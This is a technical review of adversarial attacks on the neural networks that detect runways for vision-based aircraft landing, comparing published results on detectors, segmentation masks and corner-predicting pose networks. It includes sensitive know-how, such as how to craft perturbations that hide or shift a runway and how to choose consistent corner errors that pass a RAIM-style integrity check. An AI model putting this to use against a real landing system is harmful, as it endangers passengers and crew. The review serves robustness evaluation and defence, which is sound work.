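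Attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation, such as DeepFool, give each image its own perturbation size at which the detector fails, which would make it easy to compare near and distant runways. That size is only an upper limit on how much change the detector tolerates, because a better search might find a smaller perturbation. These attacks can also be slow. In *Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery* (2023), which tested classifiers of overhead images, DeepFool took 226 seconds on average, longer than FGSM or PGD.

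### From one label to thousands of boxes

A classifier gives each image one label, so the attacker only has to change that label. A detector can miss or misplace an object. It can also give the object the wrong class, as Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*. Attacks that swap labels have no direct equivalent for a network whose only class is "runway", because it has no second label to assign.

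The gradient step needs no change, but the attacker has to decide which candidate boxes to attack, which loss to use and what counts as success. YOLOv3 lays three grids over the image, with cells 32, 16 and 8 pixels wide, and predicts three boxes per cell. That makes 4,032 candidates for a 256×256 image and 64,512 for a 1024×1024 one.

*NumbOD* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) selects two groups of candidate boxes for each object to avoid irrelevant ones: the boxes with the highest IoU, and the best-placed boxes that also have the correct label. It then attacks both groups at once.

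The confidence threshold and non-maximum suppression each either keep a box or delete it, so neither provides a smooth gradient for an attacker to follow. Attackers usually compute the gradient from the raw candidate boxes, before these steps, and then run the whole detector to see whether the perturbation worked.

### How the loss decides the failure

TOG, a family of attacks that Chow and colleagues published in 2020, shows how the choice of loss produces different failures in the same network. The name refers to the gradient of the objectness score. During training, each candidate has a target t of 1 if it should contain an object and 0 if it should not. If o is its objectness, the loss for that candidate is

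−t · log(o) − (1 − t) · log(1 − o).

To hide the runway, the attacker sets every target to 0, as if the image were empty, and changes the pixels to lower the loss. The slope of this loss with respect to a candidate's logit equals the candidate's objectness, o. A candidate with an objectness of 0.88 therefore influences the perturbation 88 times as strongly as one with 0.01, so the attack concentrates on the boxes around the runway even though the attacker doesn't specify where it is.

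To create false runways, the attacker sets the targets to 1. The slope then has size 1 − o, so thousands of background candidates with an objectness near 0 each contribute almost the maximum, while the confident candidates on the real runway contribute very little. This tends to fill the picture with false boxes. To create only one false runway, on a particular road, the attacker would need to restrict the loss to the candidates there.

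The box coordinates have a separate loss, commonly smooth L1, which for a coordinate error d equals 0.5d² when |d| is below 1 and |d| − 0.5 otherwise. Its slope has the same sign as the error, so an attacker who only raises this loss pushes each edge farther in the direction it was already wrong. The attacker therefore does not choose where the box goes.

The attack by Zhou and colleagues pulls both corners that define a box towards the top-left corner of the image, which shrinks the box and moves it off the object. It also lowers the score of the correct class and raises that of the background. On COCO, nine detectors had an mAP@50 of 48% to 61% on clean images and no more than 5.5% under this combined attack.

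Dai et al. change the shape of the box by supplementing the usual losses for position, class and confidence with one that stretches the longer side and shortens the other. This can backfire on densely packed objects. Detection of vehicles rose from 0.28% to 2.19% because a stretched box sometimes landed on a neighbouring vehicle and counted as correct. An approach image usually shows few runways, so this effect would seldom protect a runway detector, except perhaps at airports with closely spaced parallel runways.

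### How non-maximum suppression helps and hinders an attack

The overlapping boxes that non-maximum suppression would normally discard give the detector some spares. Suppose three candidates overlap enough for only one to survive, and the attacker changes one confidence at a time:

| Candidate | IoU with the true runway | Clean confidence | Attack lowers A | Attack raises C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
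| A | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Surviving box | | A | B | C |

Lowering the confidence of only the highest-scoring candidate box does not hide the runway, because another candidate takes its place. The attacker has to push every candidate box for the runway below the detection threshold. A perturbation that weakens one often weakens the others, because neighbouring candidates depend on largely the same pixels.

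An attacker can misplace the runway without moving any candidate's coordinates by raising the confidence of C. The suppression step then deletes the two better boxes, and the detector returns C, which fails at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Winter and colleagues describe a published method, ShiftAttack, that works this way. A defence that checked only whether the predicted coordinates had changed would miss this attack.

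Other methods attack the suppression step. Daedalus shrinks the candidate boxes until they no longer overlap, so suppression keeps them all and the output fills with false positives. PhantomSponges adds so many non-existent objects that the detector slows down. A landing system needs a position several times a second, so this delay could be as harmful as getting no position at all.

### A runway detector under attack

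Lébé and colleagues trained their detectors on about 57,000 images from LARD 2.0, resized to 1024×1024 pixels. They measured clean accuracy on all roughly 52,000 test images but attacked only a random 1,000, because attacking images of this size is slow. They used 40 steps of PGD to raise either the class loss or the box loss, and 50 steps for the two TOG attacks. SSD scores each candidate as runway or background and has no separate objectness score, so attacking its class loss has a similar effect to attacking objectness.

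The table gives mAP@50 out of 100. Its last row comes from KITTI, a dataset of street scenes, and is not runway evidence.

| Detector and data | Clean | PGD, class loss | PGD, box loss | TOG, false objects | TOG, hidden objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, runways | 95.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 16.0 |
| SLipSSD, runways | 95.4 | 17.2 | 15.4 | 34.8 | 24.4 |
| LipSSD, runways | 94.8 | 22.4 | 20.3 | 45.8 | 47.7 |
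| SSD, street scenes | 79.8 | 22.9 | 27.5 | 21.1 | 32.7 |

The perturbation was limited to an ℓ2 norm of 1.0, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. This limit applies to the whole image, so it is not a per-pixel ε. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a 1024×1024 colour image, would change each colour value by only 0.14 on the 0–255 scale.

The attacks could also concentrate the change in a small area. A distant runway that fills 7 by 16 pixels has 336 colour values, and the budget would allow a change of about 14 levels in each. An ℓ2 limit that is very strict for an attack on the whole frame is therefore rather loose for an attack on one small object.

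The ordinary SSD lost far more accuracy on runways than on street scenes at the same perturbation limit, and object size may be one reason. Lébé and colleagues note that a LARD image usually contains one very small object or a few, while a KITTI image has many objects of varying size. A small box needs only a slight shift to fail at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The box-loss attack did the most damage on runways but not on street scenes, which fits this explanation, although it beat the class-loss attack on runways by only one point.

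The score of 16.0 for hidden runways is harder to interpret, because mAP depends on the ranking of boxes. A correct box whose confidence has dropped to 0.05 can still count towards mAP if no wrong box outranks it, but a landing system with a threshold of 0.25 would discard it. The attack may therefore have hidden more runways from a working system than the score indicates.

The other two detectors are designed to be less sensitive to input changes. A network has a Lipschitz constant K if a change of size ‖δ‖₂ in its input changes its output by at most K‖δ‖₂. Lébé and colleagues built LipSSD from layers that do not amplify changes, except for one pooling layer, and left the part that predicts box coordinates unconstrained. SLipSSD loosens the constraint to gain accuracy on difficult data.

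LipSSD kept almost all its clean accuracy on runways and did much better than the ordinary SSD under every attack. Training took about twice as long, but the finished network runs at the same speed. LipSSD still lost more than three-quarters of its accuracy under both PGD attacks, and its design does not provide a certified bound on the final boxes.

These are strong results for one architecture, on synthetic images, at one perturbation limit. Li and colleagues instead fine-tuned a runway network on pairs of clean and adversarial images to make it more robust.

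### Vehicle detection at different ranges

Van Lier and colleagues provide useful evidence on how range affects an attack, although their targets were vehicles. They used TOG to compute a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker adds to every frame. They trained it on vehicles 1,500 m from the camera and tested it at other distances, with an ε of 8/255 on the 0–1 scale:

| Range (m) | mAP@50, clean | mAP@50, attacked | Reduction |
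|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 2,000 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 94% |
| 2,500 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 78% |
| 3,000 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 84% |
| 3,500 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 84% |
| 4,000 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 4,500 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 100% |

The average reduction is 88.6% and the median is about 90%, although the abstract reports a median above 95%. The complete loss at 4,500 m means little, because the detector found almost nothing there even without the attack.

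With a pattern that works at many ranges, an attacker would not need to compute a new one for every frame of an approach. It is unclear whether a single pattern could work for a whole landing. The vehicles' apparent size varied by a factor of 4.5 between the nearest and farthest tests, while a runway's apparent width grows about twentyfold between 6,000 m and 280 m.

The team also varied ε. In that test, the clean mAP was 0.59, and it fell to 0.39 at an ε of 4/255, 0.16 at 6/255 and 0.03 at 8/255. At 4/255, however, the detector still found 72% of the vehicles, compared with 70% without the pattern, and its precision rose from 0.72 to 0.85. Runway tests should report both mAP and recall, because an attack can cut mAP by a third, as this one did at 4/255, without reducing recall.

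Attacks were much more effective against the exact system they were computed for. Van Lier and colleagues trained separate detectors for daytime infrared, nighttime infrared and visible-light video. A pattern computed for daytime infrared cut the mAP by up to 97% on daytime infrared video, by 39% on nighttime infrared and by 29% on visible light. The visible-light pattern cut the mAP on the other two by only 7% and 2%. Because both the images and the detector changed in these tests, the results do not show which change weakened the attack.

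Van Lier and colleagues point out that the pattern also adds fine detail that camera optics would not normally produce, which could enlarge losslessly compressed files or show up in a frequency analysis. A landing system could monitor for these signs, although an attacker who knew about the monitor could try to avoid them.

### Box deformation in overhead images

The attack by Dai et al. reduced the YOLOv4 detector's mAP from 89.52% to 0.8%, while iterated FGSM without the deformation loss reduced it to 3.08%. They describe the difference as a 74% improvement, which makes it look large even though both attacks left the detector practically useless.

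The comparison also favours the new method because Dai et al. tried many weightings of the losses and judged them on the test images. One weighting reached 2.36% without the deformation loss and 1.46% with it. On a large YOLOv5 network, a version of PGD with a varying step size did slightly better than the deformation attack, reducing mAP to 3.09% compared with 3.18%.

These attacks needed only small changes to the images, which is more important for runways. Iterated FGSM brought all five tested networks below 7.2% with a perturbation of 6 levels out of 255. Overhead images, like approach images, show small objects on complicated ground, but the camera looks straight down and the objects do not grow from frame to frame.

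### The February 2026 comparison

Winter and colleagues ran four recent attacks on seven detectors of everyday objects. All the detectors had trained on COCO, and the test images came from another general dataset, VOC2007. The table shows the relative loss of mAP@50 for three of the attacks and four of the detectors:

| Detector | OSFD | EBAD | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 91.3% | 74.5% | 16.0% |
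| Faster R-CNN | 90.7% | 72.5% | 17.2% |
| YOLOX | 84.3% | 12.1% | 19.1% |
| DINO | 27.3% | 4.5% | 2.3% |

OSFD distorts the features inside a network and can cause any kind of error. Winter and colleagues computed its perturbations on YOLOv3 alone, so the other three rows show transfer to other networks. EBAD is designed to change object labels. Its perturbations were computed on both YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, so only the YOLOX and DINO rows show transfer. PhantomSponges is a universal perturbation, also computed on YOLOv3.

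EBAD's scores overstate the danger to a runway detector. When Winter and colleagues merged all the classes into one, so that only finding and locating objects mattered, EBAD lowered YOLOv3's average precision by 19.5%, while OSFD lowered it by 93.5%. A runway network with one class resembles the merged case, so a large drop in ordinary mAP on everyday objects may come mostly from label errors that it cannot make.

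DINO, which uses a transformer design, resisted every attack better than the others. But its loss rose to 40.2% when Winter and colleagues computed OSFD on a Mask R-CNN whose backbone, the part of a network that extracts image features, came from the same transformer family. Some of DINO's apparent robustness may therefore come from its differences from the networks used to compute the perturbations. The comparison included no attack computed from DINO's own gradients, so it does not show how well DINO would resist a white-box attack.

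Small differences between implementations of the same detector can also change how well an attack works. Winter and colleagues tested TOG on two implementations of YOLOv3. The untargeted version cut the mAP from 78.7% to 1.9% on the implementation that came with the attack, but only from 75.8% to 59.5% on the other. An attacker who knew that an aircraft used YOLOv3 but lacked its exact weights could therefore do far less damage with this method.

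Resizing weakened another attack, AFOG, even though the attack used the target's own gradients. DETR, an earlier transformer detector, had an mAP of 13.2% when it received the perturbed image at the size used by the attack. Scaling the image back to its original dimensions raised the mAP to 66.6%, compared with 80.3% on clean images. Runway systems often resize camera frames too, so a test that perturbs the resized image may greatly overestimate what an attacker could do by perturbing the full frame.

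The stated ε can also be misleading. It limits the change to the final image in EBAD but the change at each step in CAA, the fourth attack, while OSFD with a setting of 5 produced changes of 7 on the 0–255 scale. OSFD had the smallest maximum pixel change of all the attacks, yet its images scored as more visibly altered than those of EBAD at an ε of 10 on a measure designed to match human perception.

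Computation time limits the use of these methods in flight. On one graphics card, OSFD took 44 seconds per image, EBAD 17 and CAA 84. An airliner flying at about 70 m/s goes from 6,000 m to 280 m in about 82 seconds, which is only enough time for OSFD to finish one image.

Adversarial training recovered much of the lost accuracy. Fine-tuning YOLOv3 on OSFD images raised its mAP under OSFD from 6.6% to 69.1%, while its clean mAP fell only from 75.8% to 73.5%. The benefit carried over only partly between attacks, as a network fine-tuned on CAA images reached 53.0% under OSFD. Replacing a quarter of the OSFD images with strongly perturbed EBAD ones barely changed the score under OSFD (68.9%) and raised the score under equally strong EBAD attacks from 53.5% to 64.8%. A runway detector has only one class, so attacks cannot make it confuse labels, and a useful training mixture would probably combine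 attacks that hide the runway, create false runways and move the box.

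## Attacks on runway segmentation and corner-finding networks

A segmentation network labels each of the 1,048,576 pixels in a 1024×1024 image, so an attacker targets those labels instead of a few confident boxes. A corner-finding network outputs only eight coordinates, two for each corner. Either output can be used almost directly to calculate the aircraft's position, so an error of a pixel or two often matters more than it would for a box.

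### How a mask attack spreads its effort

FGSM and PGD work on masks as they do on boxes, but the loss is an average over all N pixels:

L = (1/N) Σ Lᵢ, with Lᵢ = −log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label of pixel i. With two labels, the slope of Lᵢ with respect to that pixel's logit has size 1 − pᵢ. A pixel that the network labels correctly with 99% confidence has a slope of only 0.01. A pixel that is already wrong, with pᵢ at 0.05, has a slope of 0.95 and pulls on the perturbation 95 times as strongly. Making it even more wrong raises the loss but doesn't change the mask, so the attack wastes part of its limited budget.

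Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, reduce this waste by weighting the correct and wrong pixels differently:

L = (1 − λ)/N · Σ(correct) Lᵢ + λ/N · Σ(wrong) Lᵢ, with λ = (t − 1)/2T at step t of T.

In a ten-step attack, λ is 0 at the first step, 0.2 at the fifth and 0.45 at the tenth. The loss therefore includes only correctly classified pixels at first, and by the end it weights correctly and incorrectly classified pixels almost equally. Keeping λ at 0 throughout works less well, because pixels that the attack has flipped no longer count in the loss and can return to the right label.

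Gu and colleagues tested on everyday photographs and street scenes, not runways. They measured accuracy by mIoU, the IoU averaged over all classes in a mask. On street scenes, 100 attack steps reduced the mIoU of PSPNet, a common segmentation network, to near zero, even though the network had been adversarially trained.

Correctly classified pixels also differ in how easily they flip. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* that attacking only the pixels with a confidence of 1 had very little effect. Their method starts with correctly classified pixels whose confidence is below 0.8 and raises that cutoff at every step, to 0.91, 0.96 and 0.98 over the first three. Segmentation networks use a pixel's surroundings to correct its label, so flipping the low-confidence pixels first leaves their neighbours with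 less of that support.

On everyday photographs, with an ε of 8/255 on the 0–1 scale, ten steps of this reweighted method brought the mIoU below 3%. Ten steps of ordinary PGD reduced a DeepLabV3 network's mIoU from 76.2% to 8.6%. The reweighting therefore makes the attack more efficient, but ordinary PGD is already enough to make the mask unusable.

The weighting may matter more for runways because they take up so little of the image. The 7×16-pixel runway from the earlier example covers at most 112 of about a million pixels. If every pixel counts equally, an attack can raise the loss by making the network label grass as runway, while the real runway is still detected. An attacker who wants the network to miss the runway can instead sum the loss over the runway pixels only. Song and colleagues use a milder weighting, 0.7 for foreground pixels and 0.3 for background, after finding that attacks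 aimed at the foreground did more damage than attacks on the whole image.

A universal perturbation can also remove a chosen class, such as pedestrians, from the masks of arbitrary images and leave the rest mostly unchanged (Metzen, 2017, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*).

### Scores that hide a missing runway

If an attack deletes a distant runway from the predicted mask, 99.99% of the pixels still have the right label. Pixel accuracy is therefore useless here, and IoU can also mislead, depending on how the evaluator averages it.

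Suppose a test set has nine distant images with 100 runway pixels each and one close image with 9,000. An attack deletes the nine distant runways and leaves the close one intact. Pooling the pixels of all ten images gives a runway IoU of 9,000/9,900, or 0.91. Averaging the IoU of each image gives 0.10.

Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, found the same effect in everyday photographs. They ran ten attacks on each image, with an ε of 8/255 on the 0–1 scale, and kept the most damaging result. One of the most robust networks still labelled 70.6% of pixels correctly, but its mIoU was 32.7% when calculated over the pooled pixels of all images and only 12.9% when averaged over images. In their examples, the attacks erased small birds from the segmentation but left much of a large one. A runway network could likewise miss the runway at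 long range while its pooled score remains reasonable.

Testing with several attacks also proved necessary. A DeepLabV3 network adversarially trained on street scenes had an image-average mIoU of 49.6% on clean images, 45.3% under one attack, and 0.02% under the ten attacks together. Networks trained on half clean and half attacked images, including some trained with SegPGD, lost practically all their accuracy. The ten networks trained only on attacked images kept some, but eight of them were much less accurate on clean images than normally trained networks. The other two, which started from an already robust backbone, stayed close to normally trained networks on clean images.

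This casts doubt on the robustness that Song and colleagues report for their adversarially trained networks. The mIoU of one network fell from 34.6% under ten steps of PGD to 21.6% under twenty, so a larger set of attacks would probably lower it further.

### Why the edges of the mask matter most

A landing system needs lines or corners, which come from the outline of the mask. Chen and colleagues, for example, use a method that straightens the ragged masks of their BARS networks. It first removes small bumps and traces the outline, then finds the centre of the mask and the point farthest from it in each of four sectors. These four points divide the outline into four sides, and the method fits a straight line to each by least squares. The four lines enclose the final runway shape.

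Pixels inside the mask barely affect the result. To see the difference, take a simplified rectangular mask, 20 pixels wide and 100 long, and let an attack relabel 100 of its 2,000 pixels as background. The fit uses one outline point per row:

| Where the 100 pixels are | IoU with the true mask | Effect on the fitted right edge |
|---|---|---|
| A hole in the middle | 0.95 | None |
| One column along the right edge | 0.95 | Moves 1 pixel inwards |
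| A wedge on the right, 2 pixels wide at the bottom | 0.95 | Moves 2 pixels inwards at the bottom, none at the top |
| A 10×10 notch in the bottom right corner | 0.95 | Moves 3.7 pixels inwards at the bottom, 1.7 outwards at the top |

With the LARD 2.0 camera, a 45 m runway is 20 pixels wide at about 2,000 m. If the system estimated range from the width of the near end, the lost column would change the estimate to 2,100 m and the notch would change it to about 2,450 m. The notch causes the largest error because least squares gives extra influence to points far from the line, especially near its ends. A fit that discards outliers would handle the notch better but could not correct the missing column, because every point on that side has shifted by the same amount.

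Chen and colleagues compare the fitted shape with the original mask and use a different method if the two overlap too little. This catches a bad fit but not an attack that shifts an edge, because the fitted shape matches the attacked mask. They apply the smoothing only to objects larger than 0.1% of the image, which for the LARD 2.0 camera and a 3,000 m runway limits it to roughly the last kilometre before the threshold.

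In the Carnegie Mellon University student project, most outliers came from masks with an IoU below 0.70. That pattern may hold for ordinary errors, which tend to degrade the whole mask, but an attacker can concentrate on the outline and cause a wrong position estimate even when the mask's IoU is 0.95. The outline is also easy to attack because, as Song and colleagues note, pixels near object boundaries are more sensitive to perturbations than those in large uniform areas.

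### Evidence from ships

No one appears to have published a digital attack on a network trained on BARS or the Runway Landing Dataset. The closest study, Bouhlal and Brust's *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, attacks a DeepLabV3+ network that segments ships in satellite images and has an IoU of 0.90 on clean validation images. It uses FGSM with an ε of 0.02 and five steps of PGD with an ε of 0.1. These values are probably on the 0–1 scale, which would make them about 5 and 25 levels out of 255.

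IoU fell under both attacks, and in one example the FGSM perturbation left a clearly visible ship without a proper mask. Ships, like distant runways, fill a small part of the frame, but they usually lie on fairly uniform water, and the network did not have to recover straight edges for a position calculation. The PGD limit is also about three times the 8/255 common in other studies. The results are therefore evidence that small-object masks can fail under attack, but they do not measure how easily a runway mask would fail.

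The BARS networks perform instance segmentation, which separates individual objects, and some of them find a box before drawing the mask inside it. An attacker could suppress the box without targeting the mask loss, so attacks on BARS networks should include both the box losses and the mask losses.

### From position error back to the image

An attacker can target a corner network more directly, because the loss can be the aircraft's position error in metres. Theau and Ducoffe built such a loss for their YOLOv8-Pose system, which passes the corners of its top candidate to the PnP solver only if the confidence is at least 0.25.

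Let E be the distance between the estimated and true positions, y the solver's estimate, k the corner coordinates and x′ the altered image. If θ holds the settings that control the alteration, the chain rule gives

∂E/∂θ = ∂E/∂y · ∂y/∂k · ∂k/∂x′ · ∂x′/∂θ.

Ordinary backpropagation gives ∂k/∂x′. ∂y/∂k is difficult to compute because a standard solver finds its answer iteratively and does not return a gradient. Theau and Ducoffe replaced the standard solver with BPnP, a 2020 solver that returns one.

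The method relies on a property of the solution. The solver looks for the position and attitude y that minimise R(y, k), the total squared distance between the predicted corners and the places where those corners would appear from y. At the minimum, the derivative of R with respect to y is zero. If the corners move slightly, y must move so that the derivative stays at zero:

R_yy · dy + R_yk · dk = 0, so ∂y/∂k = −R_yy⁻¹ · R_yk.

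Here R_yy and R_yk are second derivatives of R. BPnP needs them only at the solution, so it doesn't have to differentiate through every trial the solver made.

The derivative of the position estimate with respect to the corner locations, ∂y/∂k, grows in size with range, because a one-pixel error moves the estimate farther when the runway is distant. This would not make PGD's perturbation larger at long range, since PGD uses only the signs of the gradient. The relative sizes of the solver's derivatives would still weight the perturbation toward the corners that move the position most.

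Theau and Ducoffe included the last factor in the chain of derivatives, ∂x′/∂θ, and searched over a roll angle and a contrast setting. They did not run a pixel attack, in which the chain would stop at ∂E/∂x′ and the attacker would shift each colour value according to the sign of its gradient.

### The search over roll and contrast

The test used 100 random LARD 2.0 images. An image counted as surviving a search if the worst position error found was at most 1,000 m. If the network missed the runway or returned fewer than four corners, the image received a penalty error of 5,000 m.

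The search for failures used APGD, random sampling of settings, and GeoRobust. APGD is a gradient attack, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. GeoRobust is a global optimizer that divides the range of settings into boxes and tests a point in each. It then subdivides the boxes that could still contain the worst error, judging by their size and the errors found so far.

| Test | Limits | Result |
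|---|---|---|
| Roll | ±2° to ±30° | GeoRobust gave the lowest survival at every limit; the gradient attack did not beat random search |
| Roll and contrast | From ±2° and 0.9–1.1 to ±30° and 0.4–2.5 | GeoRobust brought survival to nearly 0% at the widest limits; the gradient attack fell behind random search |
| Roll and contrast, limited time | ±10° and 0.7–1.4, up to 5 seconds per image | Median error levelled off near 500 m for the gradient attack and passed 1,000 m within 2 seconds for GeoRobust |
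| Roll, by distance | Up to 45° | With GeoRobust, 90% of images failed at about 15° of roll below 2,600 m and about 30° farther out |

A separate test varied only roll, within ±15°. After ten rounds, GeoRobust had narrowed the possible location of the worst angle to less than 20% of that range.

The gradient attack's failure here is not evidence about how well PGD works on pixels, because this attack searched over only one or two settings rather than millions of pixel values. When Lébé and colleagues attacked an ordinary SSD runway detector with PGD on pixels, the detector lost nearly all its accuracy.

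Theau and Ducoffe attribute the failure to the shape of the loss. They rule out the substitute solver, BPnP, as a cause because its typical error was close to that of the standard solver. With predicted corners on 1,000 clean images, the median error was 238.0 m for BPnP and 201.3 m for the standard solver. But BPnP's mean error was 58.6% of the distance, compared with a median of 6.8%, so it must have been badly wrong on some images. An attack searches for such extreme cases, and a misleading gradient there could have contributed to the attack's poor result.

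They also treat images that resist rolls of up to 45° as part of a guaranteed robustness zone. A search alone doesn't justify that conclusion, especially since GeoRobust found failures that the gradient attack missed. GeoRobust's convergence guarantee requires the error to change smoothly and the same candidate box to remain the highest-ranked. When the network fails to detect the runway, the error jumps to 5,000 m and the guarantee no longer applies.

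### What the 1,000 m threshold hides

A fixed limit of 1,000 m means something very different at each end of the approach. In the simplified system that judges range from width, these are the errors needed to place the aircraft 1,000 m too far away:

| True distance (m) | True width (pixels) | Width at the failure limit (pixels) | Error needed (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
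| 2,600 | 15.4 | 11.1 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 39.9 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 280 | 142.6 | 31.2 | 111.4 |

Theau and Ducoffe found that close images needed only half as much roll to fail as distant ones, although by this measure distant images should fail most easily. One possible explanation is that when rolling an image makes the network miss a close runway, the error jumps to the 5,000 m penalty, however small the corner errors were before. They do not report missed runways separately from wrong positions, so this explanation cannot be tested from the survival rates.

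The training images may also have contributed. LARD 2.0 includes bank angles of up to 30° in its farthest segment but only 10° in its nearest. Most images failed at about 30° and 15° respectively, which is roughly in line with those limits. The network may have failed on bank angles it had rarely or never seen at that range, in which case adding steeper banks to the close training images would help.

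The survival cutoff also allows some dangerous errors. At 280 m before the runway threshold, an aircraft on a 3° path is about 30 m above the ground. A position estimate 50 m too high would easily pass the test, and so would one 900 m (20 runway widths) to the side. The gradient attack's median error of 500 m is therefore serious, even if the attack looks weak beside GeoRobust.

Separate limits for height and sideways error that tighten as the aircraft descends would be more informative than a fixed limit in metres, as would a test of the whole landing. *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* tests whole landings in X-Plane, using a search tool named Breach to look for simulated landings that violate written requirements. The camera system controls the aircraft in these simulations, so an estimation error counts only if it makes the landing violate a requirement.

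### Whether pixel noise is the wrong test

Theau and Ducoffe argue that validation should concentrate on disturbances that a flight can produce. Their results partly support this, because they show that a network can fail under plausible combinations of roll and contrast, an important weakness that a team testing only pixel noise would miss. However, Theau and Ducoffe did not test whether a network that passes the roll and contrast search also withstands pixel changes. There is little reason to expect it to, since roll and contrast cover very few of the ways an image can change.

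Some ordinary disturbances, such as sensor noise and compression errors, also alter many pixels independently, unlike a change in roll or contrast. A pixel attack exaggerates their danger, but a search over roll does not test for them. GeoRobust could not test for them either, because it divides the range of each setting to form boxes, and the number of boxes grows too quickly with the number of settings. Splitting each range in three produces 9 boxes for two settings and 59,049 for ten.

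A deliberate attacker who can alter the camera frames has no reason to limit the changes to weather and aircraft motion. Without that access, an attacker cannot choose the bank angle or the light. *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* argues that physical attacks on road vehicles, such as printed patches and billboards, which require no access to the vehicle's software, need more attention. The same is probably true of runways, where an object near the threshold is a more realistic threat than an altered video stream.

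### Checking the corners against each other

A landing system can also try to detect bad corners while it is running. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts RAIM (Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring), which satellite navigation receivers use to detect when one signal is inconsistent with the others. The adapted version checks for runway corners that no real camera position could produce.

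The network takes a 224×224-pixel crop around the runway and predicts each corner's coordinates, together with a standard deviation σ for each coordinate. The check then has three steps:

1. Compute the position and attitude that best fit the four corners, giving less weight to uncertain ones.
2. Project the real runway corners back into the image from that position and measure the differences r between these points and the predictions.
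3. Add up the squares of r/σ and raise an alarm if the total is too large.

Four corners provide eight coordinates, and position and attitude use up six of them, which leaves two degrees of freedom for the check. If the errors follow the predicted Gaussian distributions, the total has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. It should exceed 9.2 by chance in 1% of frames and 13.8 in 0.1%. (The printed pseudocode appears to have its two outcomes reversed, because it rejects frames with a high probability density, which are those with small differences.)

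Valentin and colleagues tested the check on LARD. On ordinary validation images, the totals closely matched the expected distribution. They then simulated a mistake they had seen the network make, in which it placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. The resulting totals were clearly distinct from the normal ones. They did not test any attacked images.

An attacker could defeat this check by choosing corner errors that are consistent with each other. Suppose an aircraft with the LARD 2.0 camera is on a 3° approach path, 2,000 m before the threshold of a 45 m by 3,000 m runway. To make it appear 100 m farther away at the same height, the attacker would have to move each near corner by about 2.6 pixels and each far corner by about 0.4 pixels. The moved corners exactly match a possible camera position, so the differences in the second step are zero and the check raises no alarm.

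Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that, for natural errors, the check gets worse as the errors at different corners become more correlated, and that it cannot detect perfectly correlated errors. Such errors may be rare by accident, but a gradient attack on the position error would tend to produce them, because the solver's estimate moves when the corners change in ways that fit a false position.

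A perturbation might also get around the check by enlarging σ, the uncertainty that the network itself predicts. Doubling every σ divides the total by four, so a total of 20, high enough to raise an alarm, would fall to an acceptable 5. A separate limit on σ would make this harder. Moving corners gradually may also be easier because the network computes each corner as a weighted average of positions across the crop. Shifting 2% of the weight to a point 100 pixels away moves the corner by 2 pixels.

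More runway points would give the check more degrees of freedom and force an attacker to control more coordinates at once, but a set of points consistent with a false position would still pass. Comparing the result with radio altimeter or inertial sensor readings would be a stronger test, because altering the camera image does not change those readings.

Another option is to inspect the image before trusting the network. Bouhlal and Brust trained classifiers to separate clean ship images from attacked ones using features such as fine texture and the error left by JPEG compression. For FGSM, the classifier missed 6 of 3,000 attacked images and wrongly flagged 14 of 3,000 clean ones. Statistics from the network's output were much less reliable, and processor load and temperature were no better than guessing.

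These results are less reassuring for a landing system than they look. Each classifier was trained on the same attack it had to detect, and no attacker tried to evade it. The features included file size, so the classifiers may have told attacked images from clean ones partly by how the team saved them. Even the low false-alarm rate would be a problem in flight. If errors in successive frames were independent, a classifier checking ten frames a second would raise about four false alarms during the 82-second approach from 6,000 m to 280 m.

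## Black-box attacks by transfer and by repeated queries

Most attacks so far relied on the gradients of the network under attack, which an outsider would rarely have for a real landing system. Ducoffe and colleagues noted in 2023 that companies working on runway detection from aircraft, such as Airbus and Daedalean, disclosed neither their networks nor their training data. An attacker could instead compute the perturbation on a substitute network and hope it transfers to the real one, or query the real system with altered images and learn from its outputs. An engineer testing a supplier's product without access to its internals has the same two options.

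### Computing the perturbation on a substitute

A substitute needs to do the same task as the target but doesn't need the same weights. Public datasets such as LARD provide labelled images for training one, and a basic detector may not need many. The landing system in *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* uses a pretrained YOLO network fine-tuned on just 450 X-Plane images with hand-drawn bounding boxes.

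An attacker who can query the target can also train a substitute model on the target's outputs. *ZOO* (2017), which presents a query-based attack on image classifiers, describes this as the usual black-box method at the time, but notes that it had worked only on small networks that classify handwritten digits.

The damage that transfers depends on how often the two networks' gradients have the same sign. Take the earlier worked example, in which a white-box step with an ε of 4/255 on the 0–1 scale lowered the runway's confidence from 0.88 to 0.25. If all the rates are equally large and the networks agree on a share q of the signs, the transferred perturbation has 2q − 1 times the white-box effect:

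| Signs that agree | Change in logit | Target's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.88 |
| 60% | −0.62 | 0.80 |
| 80% | −1.85 | 0.54 |
| 100% | −3.08 | 0.25 |

With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the target would still detect the runway at 80% agreement. But even 60% agreement has nearly 90 times the typical effect of random signs, so a larger ε might make the target miss the runway.

### Shared training data in ship detectors

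A search of arXiv found no clear case of a black-box pixel attack on a runway network. The search did not cover aerospace conferences or Chinese-language journals, so such a test may exist.

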